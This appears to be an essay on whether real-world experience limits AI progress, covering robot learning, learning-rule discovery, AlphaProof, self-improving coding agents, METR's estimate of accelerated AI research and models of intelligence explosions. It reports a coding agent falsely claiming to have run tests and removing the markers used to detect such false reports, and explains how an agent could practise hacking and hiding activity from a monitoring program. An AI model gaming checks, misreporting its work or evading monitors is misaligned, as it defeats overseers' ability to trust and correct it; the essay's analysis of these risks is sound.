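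The company's partners and investors suggest that its agents will get much of their experience in simulation. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, in which Huang and Lin explain why Sequoia invested, describes an agent that learns without any human data "in a world built to teach it". NVIDIA, which is designing computing systems with Ineffable, expects AI to move towards models that learn "through simulation and experience". A London job listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*, and Silver's plan, mentioned earlier, to develop the technology in simulations also suggest a reliance on simulation. None of this rules out laboratories or robots later.

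According to NVIDIA, the agent has to act, observe, score and update in tight loops, which strains memory and the connections between chips. These computing limits would matter much less if the agent spent most of its time waiting for cells to grow.

If this is the plan, Silver and Sutton are now taking different routes around the limit they proposed. Silver's company seems to be building simulated worlds for its agents, while Sutton wants agents to build their own models from contact with the real world. Silver's route could be much faster, but unlike Sutton's, it doesn't test what agents learn against the real world. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that "derives the laws of physics from first principles". An agent in a simulated universe could work out the laws its programmers had put there, and it might become very good at science in the process, but it would still have to run experiments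 in the real world to find out whether the same laws hold here.

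## Can better learning algorithms manage with less experience?

A learning algorithm is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. Practising inside a learned world model is one of several ways to improve sample efficiency. A robot arm that needs 1,000 tries instead of 100,000 finishes in a hundredth of the time, so real-world time becomes less of a limit as sample efficiency improves.

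### Where the savings come from

The hypothetical arm from earlier needed 100,000 tries to pick up a cup partly because it started with no knowledge. If its camera images go through a neural network already trained on many photographs, the arm doesn't have to use tries learning to tell a cup from a table.

A learning algorithm can also use each try more than once. Some algorithms learn only from the latest policy's tries, then throw the data away. Others store every try in a replay buffer, so a robot arm can still learn in the afternoon from a lucky grasp in the morning.

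A robot arm that moves at random may need hundreds of tries to get its first success, and until then every reward is 0. A person can end that search by taking the controls when the gripper goes the wrong way and demonstrating the right movement.

The arm can also choose tries that give it more information. Suppose it has 1,000 settings for how hard to grip a cup, and only one is right. Too weak a grip drops the cup, and too strong a grip cracks it. Going through the settings in order could take 1,000 tries. If the arm always tries the middle of the remaining settings, each failure rules out at least half of them, so it needs at most ten tries. *E2HiL* (2026) applies a related idea to real robots, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to select the samples they learn from.

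### Learning to walk in an hour

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained a four-legged robot to walk, starting on its back, without a simulator or demonstrations. The robot stored its experience in a replay buffer and used it to train a world model. It practised thousands of short imagined movements in parallel inside the model, each lasting less than a second. It rolled off its back within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour. A standard algorithm without a world model learned only to roll over in the same time.

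Robot arms took longer, needing eight to ten hours to learn to move objects between two bins at close to the speed of a person controlling them with a joystick. One had trained after dark, and its performance collapsed when the sun came up. It needed about five more hours to recover.

Two years later, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system that combined most of the other ways to learn from less experience. Its vision network had already learned from photographs. For each task, a person first recorded examples of success and failure to train a second network to give the rewards. The person then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practised while the person watched and took over when it got stuck. Each update drew half its data from the human examples and half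 from the robot's own experience.

Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn. They included plugging a memory card into a computer, assembling parts of an IKEA shelf, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Fitting a flexible belt around two pulleys took 6 hours. The robots then succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task, although a robot that fails 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score.

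Without human demonstrations or corrections, the robots never succeeded on any of the three tasks used for this comparison. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, they plugged in the memory card 48 percent of the time and never fitted a part to a car dashboard. Demonstrations alone were enough for flipping an object in a pan.

The memory-card robot trained for an hour and a half. Even at the finished policy's speed, it could have made only about 1,100 attempts in that time. Google's QT-Opt needed 580,000 grasps, but some of the difference comes from HIL-SERL's narrower goal. HIL-SERL learned one job with one kind of part, while QT-Opt's robots learned to pick up objects they had never seen.

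### Robot practice in 2026

Several teams have since improved on HIL-SERL. *WorldSample* (2026) added a world model that generates extra experience. Across five tasks, the average success rate rose from 56 to 82 percent and average training time fell from 83 to 64 minutes. PACT, described in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), produced similar gains by making better use of human corrections. On its hardest task, an assembly job, PACT succeeded 62.5 percent of the time after 122 minutes of training, compared with 10 percent for HIL-SERL after 140 minutes.

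HIL-SERL averaged less than 60 percent in both comparisons, although it had scored 100 percent in its developers' tests. The tasks were different, so training times from one laboratory are a poor guide to how long a new task will take to learn in another.

An easy task can take very little practice. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports that a robot learned to put a peg in a hole with over 90 percent success within the first few minutes, though a harder version of the task needed human help for longer.

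In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) started with one of Physical Intelligence's large robot models, which could already do many jobs roughly. They left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the movements it generated. After at most a few hours of practice, success on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20 to 65 percent. The robots also did the hardest parts of some tasks up to three times as fast. A 65 percent success rate is too low for most factories, but the experiment shows that a robot may need little new practice once developers have trained the large model.

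These methods still take a lot of human time. In PACT's tests, a person controlled the robot for 47 percent of its steps with HIL-SERL and 32 percent with PACT. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced the person's corrections with automatic ones. Its method needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks, but the researchers kept the starting conditions the same, which makes a task much easier.

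A narrow skill with quick feedback now takes minutes or hours of physical practice to learn. Real-world time could still slow AI down if it had to learn thousands of different jobs, or jobs that take people years to master.

### Designing a better learner in a data centre

Tom Davidson thinks AI could learn even those jobs quickly. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he accepts that today's algorithms would need an enormous amount of data to automate the whole economy. Current language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. But he expects AI to get much better at AI research before it learns most other jobs.

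His argument starts with a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without more computer chips. This would happen inside data centres and require little physical experience. The resulting AI would design a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. With that algorithm, AI could learn most jobs from a few months of real-world data.

Davidson describes four ways to get such an algorithm:

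- AI might find better methods for training a network from scratch.
- It might get better at in-context learning, which means picking up a skill from the material in front of it without changing its weights.
- It might turn a little real data into a lot of useful synthetic data.
- It might find an approach unlike today's neural networks.

He is unsure about the first, because it isn't clear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved. But he thinks some combination will work, since human brains show that efficient learning is possible. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a teenager who learns to drive in 40 hours has already spent 17 years seeing and moving around. An AI would need some equivalent of those years, although developers would only have to provide it once.

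The real-world data would be easy to collect if people cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would produce about 300 years of experience. Davidson expects some companies to refuse, because their data gives them an advantage over competitors. But an AI company could offer to train a model that only the data's owner may use, and a company that refused might lose business to competitors that had accepted. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

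A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter suggested that an intelligence explosion might be difficult or impossible until AI is already about as sample-efficient as people. Researchers need good judgement about which experiments are worth running, and they have to keep updating it from a small number of results as the field changes. If AI can't do this, it may never manage to design a more efficient learner. Davidson thinks AI could make up for poor sample efficiency with its speed, its knowledge and the number of copies running. He also expects other data shortages to slow the explosion but not stop it.

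### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Critics say that a learning algorithm designed in a data centre might not work outside one. Davidson replies that they confuse trained networks with the algorithms that train them. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was invented for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Humans can also do string theory with brains that evolved for life on the savannah.

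This distinction is sound, but Davidson's examples are all famous successes, and an algorithm that works in only one field doesn't become famous. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) reports that moving a reinforcement-learning algorithm from video games to robots usually takes "substantial effort, expertise and computational resources", because engineers have to readjust its settings.

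DayDreamer provides evidence for both sides. Its algorithm had done well in video games, and it worked on four real robots with the same settings. But Wu and colleagues also tried two other algorithms that had done well in games, and in the hours available, both learned only to pick objects up and drop them back into the same bin. They might have succeeded with more practice, but an efficient algorithm is not supposed to need much more.

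Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind team that included David Silver, tested this more directly. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, they had a computer find the learning rule, which determines how an agent changes in response to experience. Researchers normally write this rule as equations, but in DiscoRL, the team's system, it is a neural network.

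DiscoRL starts with a random, useless learning rule. Many agents learn with this same rule, each in its own game. The system measures how well they do, works out how to change the rule so that they would do better, and repeats. The agents also make predictions whose meaning is not fixed in advance, so training the rule also determines how they are used. Some of these predictions turned out to identify large upcoming rewards.

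The researchers then froze the rule and trained new agents with it in games that had not been used to discover it. The new agents started with the learning method but no skills from earlier agents. Disco57, a rule discovered on 57 Atari games, worked on two other collections of games with very different images and controls. The team then added those collections to the discovery process to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Across their tests, DiscoRL beat or competed with the best existing algorithms, and it improved as they added more games to the discovery process.

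Discovering a rule takes a huge amount of experience. *GREMLIN* (2026), a later attempt at the same kind of discovery on a smaller budget, reports that Disco57 took about 34.2 billion steps of play to reach its best version. The walking robot in DayDreamer made 20 movements a second, so one such robot would need 54 years for that many steps. But DiscoRL's agents played computer games in parallel, and discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores. This supports Davidson's plan, since a data centre can supply far more digital experience than any robot could collect, and the resulting rule may then reduce the practice needed elsewhere.

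DiscoRL is only a partial test, because all the unseen environments were also computer games. Oh and colleagues didn't try the rule on a robot or on any task with a long wait for results.

The rule's behaviour can depend on the details of the task, even among simple digital tasks. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested DiscoRL on a small grid game whose rules changed partway through. Removing an auxiliary part of the system slightly improved average performance after the change on an 8-by-8 grid, but made it much worse on a 16-by-16 grid. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) placed Disco103 among partners that were also learning. Disco103 behaved differently from a standard hand-designed algorithm, and adjusting the settings didn't remove the difference. Many real jobs involve other people who learn and adapt, so developers would need to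 test for this kind of problem before relying on a rule discovered in games.

The evidence makes it plausible that an algorithm developed on software would be useful in the physical world. It doesn't yet show that the algorithm would be as efficient there, which Davidson's timetable requires. He suggests testing each new algorithm on very different digital tasks and a few physical ones, then improving it and testing again. This seems like the right approach, but each physical test would take as long as the task itself.

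### How much can a genius learn from a falling apple?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that the limit on sample efficiency is far above anything people have seen. In the story, people are much cleverer than they are today. One day the stars begin to flicker in a code, sending one bit (a 0 or a 1) per second. The message stops after about six weeks. It contains half a megabyte of data, less than a typical phone photo. Scientists study it for years and conclude that it may be a picture from a universe with five dimensions of space. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the fifth, they can predict almost exactly what it will show.

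Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though perhaps not as the hypothesis it considered most likely.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that, on average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But 20 perfectly informative bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million, and a webcam image contains millions of bits. Most of those bits repeat each other or have nothing to do with gravity, but Yudkowsky argues that people still extract far less than the limit allows.

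In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist objects that the video would fit too many theories. The apple might fall because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything equally, or because the room is inside an accelerating spaceship. Two apples side by side do attract each other, but in ten seconds the attraction would move them only about a millionth of a millimetre, and the slightest draught would hide it. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of force in the 1790s using heavy balls in an apparatus he had shielded from draughts. The essay shows readers pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without Newton's law of gravity or general relativity.

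Probability theory makes the objection precise. For two theories A and B and some data D:

P(A given D) / P(B given D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D given A) / P(D given B)]

The left side is how strongly the learner should favour A after seeing the data. The first factor on the right is how strongly it favoured A beforehand, and the second compares how well the theories predicted the data. If both predicted it equally well, the second factor is 1 and the data doesn't change the learner's preference. A learner that started out favouring A by three to one will still do so after a million such frames, however intelligent it is.

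Yudkowsky's defenders in the comments point out that he claimed only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity. One adds that the theory might look as simple as Newton's to a mind good enough at mathematics. Both points are reasonable, and the physicist's essay doesn't refute this modest claim. But thinking of a theory doesn't show that it's true, and an AI often has to determine which theory is right in order to build something that works or cure someone.

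In Yudkowsky's own story, the scientists need very little new data but have to wait ten years for it. After years of work on the first picture, the cleverest people on Earth have two theories and can't choose between them. When the second picture begins to arrive, its first 128 bits, about two minutes of data, rule out the leading versions of one theory.

### Fewer trials, but the same delay

Greater sample efficiency reduces the number of trials, and sometimes the number of serial rounds, but it can't shorten the wait for each result. If a drug trial needs 160 patients instead of 320, the company can recruit them faster, but each patient still has to take the drug for 52 weeks.

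The most sample-efficient method can even be the slowest. Suppose a company wants to know how much of an additive will help a paint survive a year outdoors. The paint cracks with too little and peels with too much, and there are 1,000 possible amounts. Starting in the middle, as the robot arm did with its grip, and halving the range after each result takes at most ten panels but up to ten years. Testing all 1,000 amounts at once takes one year. A good compromise is to test 31 evenly spaced amounts in the first year and up to 31 amounts within the most promising gap in the second, which takes at most 62 panels and two years. When results are slow, a sensible AI will often run more experiments than it strictly needs, because the extra experiments are less of a burden than a longer wait.

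The same delay limits Davidson's plan to collect data. If 1,000 teachers wore cameras from September to December, they would record about 300 years of teaching but no results from the summer exams. An AI could learn from the recordings to teach about as well as those teachers, which may be all that automating their jobs requires. Schools' old records could add past exam results, but only for methods that teachers had already tried. AI could therefore take over most jobs as quickly as Davidson expects and still have to wait as long as people do to find out whether its own ideas are better.

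## How far can AI improve on digital experience alone?

AI research can avoid many of these waits because researchers can test a new way of training a language model entirely on computers. This is the most direct challenge to the claim that real-world time slows AI progress.

Silver and Sutton's original proposal also includes digital experience, with agents that run code, call other programs, and operate a computer through the same screens and menus as a person. Sutton has said that an agent that learns from experience could live entirely on the internet. Some of its experience would still be slow, since an online shop, for example, may need months to win its customers' trust. But it could also practise on a huge number of tasks that produce a result in seconds.

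### Learning from tests

Suppose a developer wants a language model to write better code. The developer collects programming tasks, each with tests that a correct program should pass. The model makes, say, eight attempts at a task, and a computer runs the tests on each one. As with the robot arm, a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The training program then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely.

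One common way to set the size of the adjustment is group relative policy optimisation, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compares attempts at the same task with each other, so it doesn't need the separate network that some methods use to estimate how well an attempt should go, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, explain. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

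advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. But if all eight pass or all eight fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing.

The model therefore learns most from tasks that it can do some of the time. There are plenty of these, even among long jobs. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 out of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. The post also mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although the results weren't perfect. (A compiler translates code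 into instructions that a chip can run, and an agent can test a new one on thousands of existing programs.)

Developers could run out of tasks of the right difficulty, but AI can help write more. Liu and colleagues describe Absolute Zero, which generates its own reasoning problems and checks the answers by running code, and R-Zero, which trains one model to set problems and another to solve them.

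### AlphaProof's hundred million proofs

Mathematics has a more dependable check than most software, which can pass all its tests and still contain a bug. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks every step of a proof and rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before, so a proof that Lean accepts is correct.

Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, as their main example of learning from experience. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with Lean. At ten proofs a day, a group of mathematicians would need about 27,000 years to write that many.

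AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on, and translating them into Lean by hand is slow. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, the developers trained a language model to translate about a million problems, from school exercises to International Mathematical Olympiad questions. The final training set contained about 80 million formal problems. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each one by proposing steps for Lean to check. When it succeeded, training made the successful steps more likely, which helped it solve harder problems later. Mistranslated problems did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise on them.

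On the hardest problems, AlphaProof failed every time and so had no successes to learn from. Its developers then trained it on many variations of a single problem, some of them easier, until it could solve the original. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. Together with another system that solved a geometry problem, it scored enough points for a silver medal. Some of the solutions took up to three days, whereas the human contestants had nine hours in total.

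Other systems have since done better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a North American university contest whose median score is often close to zero. AxiomProver and another system, Aristotle, have also written Lean proofs that settle open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

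These systems' results come only partly from practice with a proof checker, because the systems build on language models that learned from human mathematics. Even so, the results show that AI can discover things nobody knew without doing any physical experiments. Kelly's objection that thinking can't supply missing information applies to cells and particles, but a mathematician can often work out missing facts from what is already known.

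### Programs that improve programs

Proving a theorem doesn't make AlphaProof better at AI research. Some systems use similar feedback to improve the software that AI itself depends on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It changes its harness, the program that gives its language model tools and instructions, but not the model itself. The system keeps an archive of working versions and in each round picks some as parents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A language model reviews the records of a parent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the parent makes by editing its own code. The system then scores the new version on a set of programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

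After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to generate several solutions and choose between them. These changes also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model.

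To test whether the agent was also getting better at improving itself, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the agent that made the changes never improved. That version did worse than the full system, which is some evidence of recursive self-improvement, and more than Luo and colleagues found in their survey of robots. Coding is a favourable case, though, because the agent both does its job and improves itself by editing code.

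The system's self-improvement was also narrow. The language model's weights, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parents all stayed fixed, so the system could find better ways to use its model but couldn't make the model itself more capable. The process wasn't especially fast either, as one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in the same year, can work on any program whose results a computer can score. The user marks the parts of the program that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies the scoring code. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scoring code tests each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more edits. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. It also found a scheduling rule that frees up an average of 0.7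 percent of Google's worldwide computing power.

AlphaEvolve's most relevant result was to speed up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it had made a small contribution to its own successor. But AlphaEvolve benefits only after Google has trained a new Gemini, so its developers estimated that each cycle would take months. People also had to choose the problems and write the scoring code.

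### METR's estimate for Anthropic

These two systems each improve a small part of AI development. The best source of evidence on the whole process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. They saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they didn't ask to try the models themselves.

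METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the trend in this score before and after October 2025 and found it about 1.9 times as steep afterward, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa writes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. Including models from other developers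 lowers the estimate to 1.4. This could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The interviews suggest that AI helps partly by making experiments quicker to implement. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

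METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Those details might have shown how much Anthropic's researchers still wait for things that AI can't speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but outsiders can't check the analysis.

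The factor of two is less certain without the redacted evidence, but METR's staff saw that evidence and mostly agreed on the estimate. Even a factor of 1.4 would be a problem for the brake claim. AI seems to have sped up AI research mainly by helping people write and test software, which doesn't require slow physical experience. People were still running the process, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs of this.

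### More from the same chips

If AI progress came mainly from more computing power, the time needed to build chip factories and data centres would still limit it. Anthropic's recent account of its own models suggests that better algorithms matter more than many outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability gains in recent years.

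On the same day, his colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had previously supported that number as a threshold for regulating AI in California. In a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded that threshold.

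Kaplan also gives evidence that reinforcement learning contributed a lot. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and developers measure their prediction error as "loss". Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and doesn't affect this number. If two models have the same pretraining loss but different abilities, the difference must come from somewhere else. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several of Kaplan's comparisons:

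| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. It scored 15.5 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, with about the same loss. GPT-4.5 was much better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. These are large gains from a kind of training that needs little or no physical experience. The index may overstate the benefit of this training, because benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning.

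Chips still matter even as algorithms improve. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Partly for this reason, Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to make researchers at least four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace of progress.

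### Where checkable practice falls short

Reward hacking is a problem here too. The Darwin Gödel Machine's language model sometimes produced false reports of having run tests. When the researchers had the system try to fix this, one version removed the markers they used to detect false reports, so it got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers found out because they kept a record of every change, but such hacking gets harder to detect as the changes become more numerous and complicated. Liu and colleagues add that such errors can build up from one round of self-improvement to the next.

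Many tasks have no good automatic check. A computer can test whether a program runs, but it can't so easily test whether the program will be simple to maintain in three years, or whether a research question is worth asking. Developers can use another AI model as a judge, but the learner may then get better at getting high scores from the judge than at doing the task. Silver and Sutton raise a similar problem with relying on human experts, whose judgement limits what an AI can learn.

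Skills learned on checkable tasks may not carry over to other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that excelled at mathematics had gained little in other fields. But when they compared training methods directly, gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over much better than gains from training on worked solutions. Poor transfer may therefore depend partly on the training method, which developers can change. Lorica, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), similarly notes that the evidence in METR's report comes largely from tasks with clear answers and may be less informative about messier work.

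Deciding what to work on is one of those messier tasks. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code was as useful as before, coding agents more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He says some of his colleagues disagree.

He supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as choosing an experiment and interpreting the results. Even if coding became instant, they would have only twice as much time for the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code suggests that the other work doesn't limit them so strictly. But a reader commenting on Kwa's note says that AI lets their team test more product ideas, yet the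 team finds good ones about as often as before. The extra code may then be worth much less than the original code.

Some digital work is also slow. An AI can set up an experiment in minutes and then wait days for a model to train, or weeks or months if the model is large. Developers can often shorten these waits with more chips, more efficient code or smaller experiments, but they can't do the same for the year that patients spend taking a drug. Other digital waits depend on people. An agent that designs a payment system may not discover a serious flaw until the busiest shopping day of the year, however many chips it has.

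### Abilities that need little physical experience

An AI can learn a skill quickly from digital experience if it can make many attempts and a computer can soon determine which ones worked. Mathematics and much of programming meet both conditions. So does a large part of AI research, such as making a model cheaper to train or faster to run. Choosing research directions fits less well because good choices can take months to produce results, but it still doesn't require robots or biological experiments.

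Hacking is very well suited to learning from digital experience alone. A developer can build a practice network, hide a string of characters on one of its computers, and reward the agent for finding it. The agent can't find the string without breaking in, so success is quick to check and hard to dispute, and failed attempts do no damage. Real targets are better defended and less predictable, but much of their software is available to anyone, so an agent can install a copy and practise on it. The agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did so entirely through software.

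The same is true of avoiding detection. An agent with a copy of a monitoring program can try thousands of ways to hide its activity and see at once which ones set off an alarm. Fraud and manipulation need human victims, and the simulated people described earlier are poor substitutes. An agent that messages thousands of real people may get its first replies within minutes, but learning how to keep someone's trust for years would take much longer.

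Biological weapons depend more on the physical world. An AI can learn from published research and use software to predict how a protein will behave, but someone has to grow an organism to find out whether a new design works. The time this takes gives some protection against new biological weapons. It gives less against known ones, because people have already done many of the experiments and an AI may only need to explain the results to someone with a laboratory.

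## Does a real-world delay stop progress from accelerating?

Even digital AI research involves waiting, because a company has to train each new model before that model can help with the next improvement. Some improvements also need a robot test or a new chip. These waits matter much more if they stay the same length while everything else gets faster.

### A wait that never gets shorter

Suppose each generation of AI does the research for the next, and does it faster than the generation before. After the research comes a wait of fixed length, perhaps for a physical test. In this invented model, the time for generation n is:

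time in months = c × q^n + d

Here c is the research time for the first generation (n = 0), q is a number below 1 that sets how quickly the research time shrinks, and d is the fixed wait. If c is 12 and q is 0.5, the research takes 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on.

| Fixed wait (d) | First generation | Tenth generation | All ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 17 hours | 24 months |
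| 1 month | 13 months | about 1 month | about 34 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | about 12 months | about 144 months |

Without a wait, any number of generations fits within 24 months, because 12 + 6 + 3 and so on never exceeds 24. Real progress would hit some other limit long before then. Later generations arrive about once a month with a one-month wait, and about once a year with a 12-month wait.

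So progress can accelerate despite a fixed wait, but the acceleration eventually stops. The number of generations per year can rise to at most 1 + c/d times its starting value, which is 13 times with a one-month wait and twice with a 12-month wait.

An AI's ability can grow very fast even if new generations arrive at a steady pace. If each generation doubles the AI's ability, one generation a month multiplies it by about 4,000 in a year, while one a year doubles it. Both are exponential growth, in which ability rises by the same percentage in each period. If each generation brings a bigger percentage gain than the last, growth is faster than exponential even on a fixed timetable. For example, an ability score that is squared once a year goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four years.

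Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves a more general version of this result. He calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the "generation time". Many economic models of AI progress leave it out and treat improvement as continuous. Under some conditions, ability in these models reaches infinity by a particular date. This can't happen if the generation time has a minimum above zero, however large each improvement is, because only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date.

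A shrinking wait can restore the acceleration. If the 12-month wait in the example also halves each time, the waits add up to less than 24 months, and every generation arrives within 48 months. If the wait shrinks more slowly, to 12 months divided by the generation's number (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), ten generations take about 59 months. The pace still keeps rising, but the waits add up without limit, so there is no date by which every generation will have arrived.

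Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. An AI can rewrite its own tools in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI shortens the loop, settle into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. Progress could still be dangerously fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would bring a decade of progress.

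The invented model makes delays look somewhat worse than they are because it assumes that research stops during the wait, but the current AI can keep working while the company trains the next one. Ord also considers a continuous version, in which the rate of progress depends on how capable the AI was some fixed time earlier. Growth can again be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity by a particular date.

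The models also treat ability as a single number, and the result depends on which measure they use. In Ord's chess example, a program's rating may rise by the same number of points each year while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Many researchers avoid this problem by modelling efficiency instead, such as how many AI researchers a company can run on the same chips. Efficiency is easier to measure, but it doesn't capture an AI getting cleverer.

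### How long does it take to train the next model?

The most obvious delay for a language model is the training run, which took about three months for a leading model in 2025. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson found that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

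He first asked how many times AI software would have to double in quality before software progress became twice as fast. His rough estimate, ignoring retraining, was five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining included, doubling the pace of progress also requires halving the time it takes to train a model. A company can do this by using one doubling in training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, rather than a better model in the same time. This raises the number of doublings from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

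Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every doubling of software, with retraining it doubles after every two.

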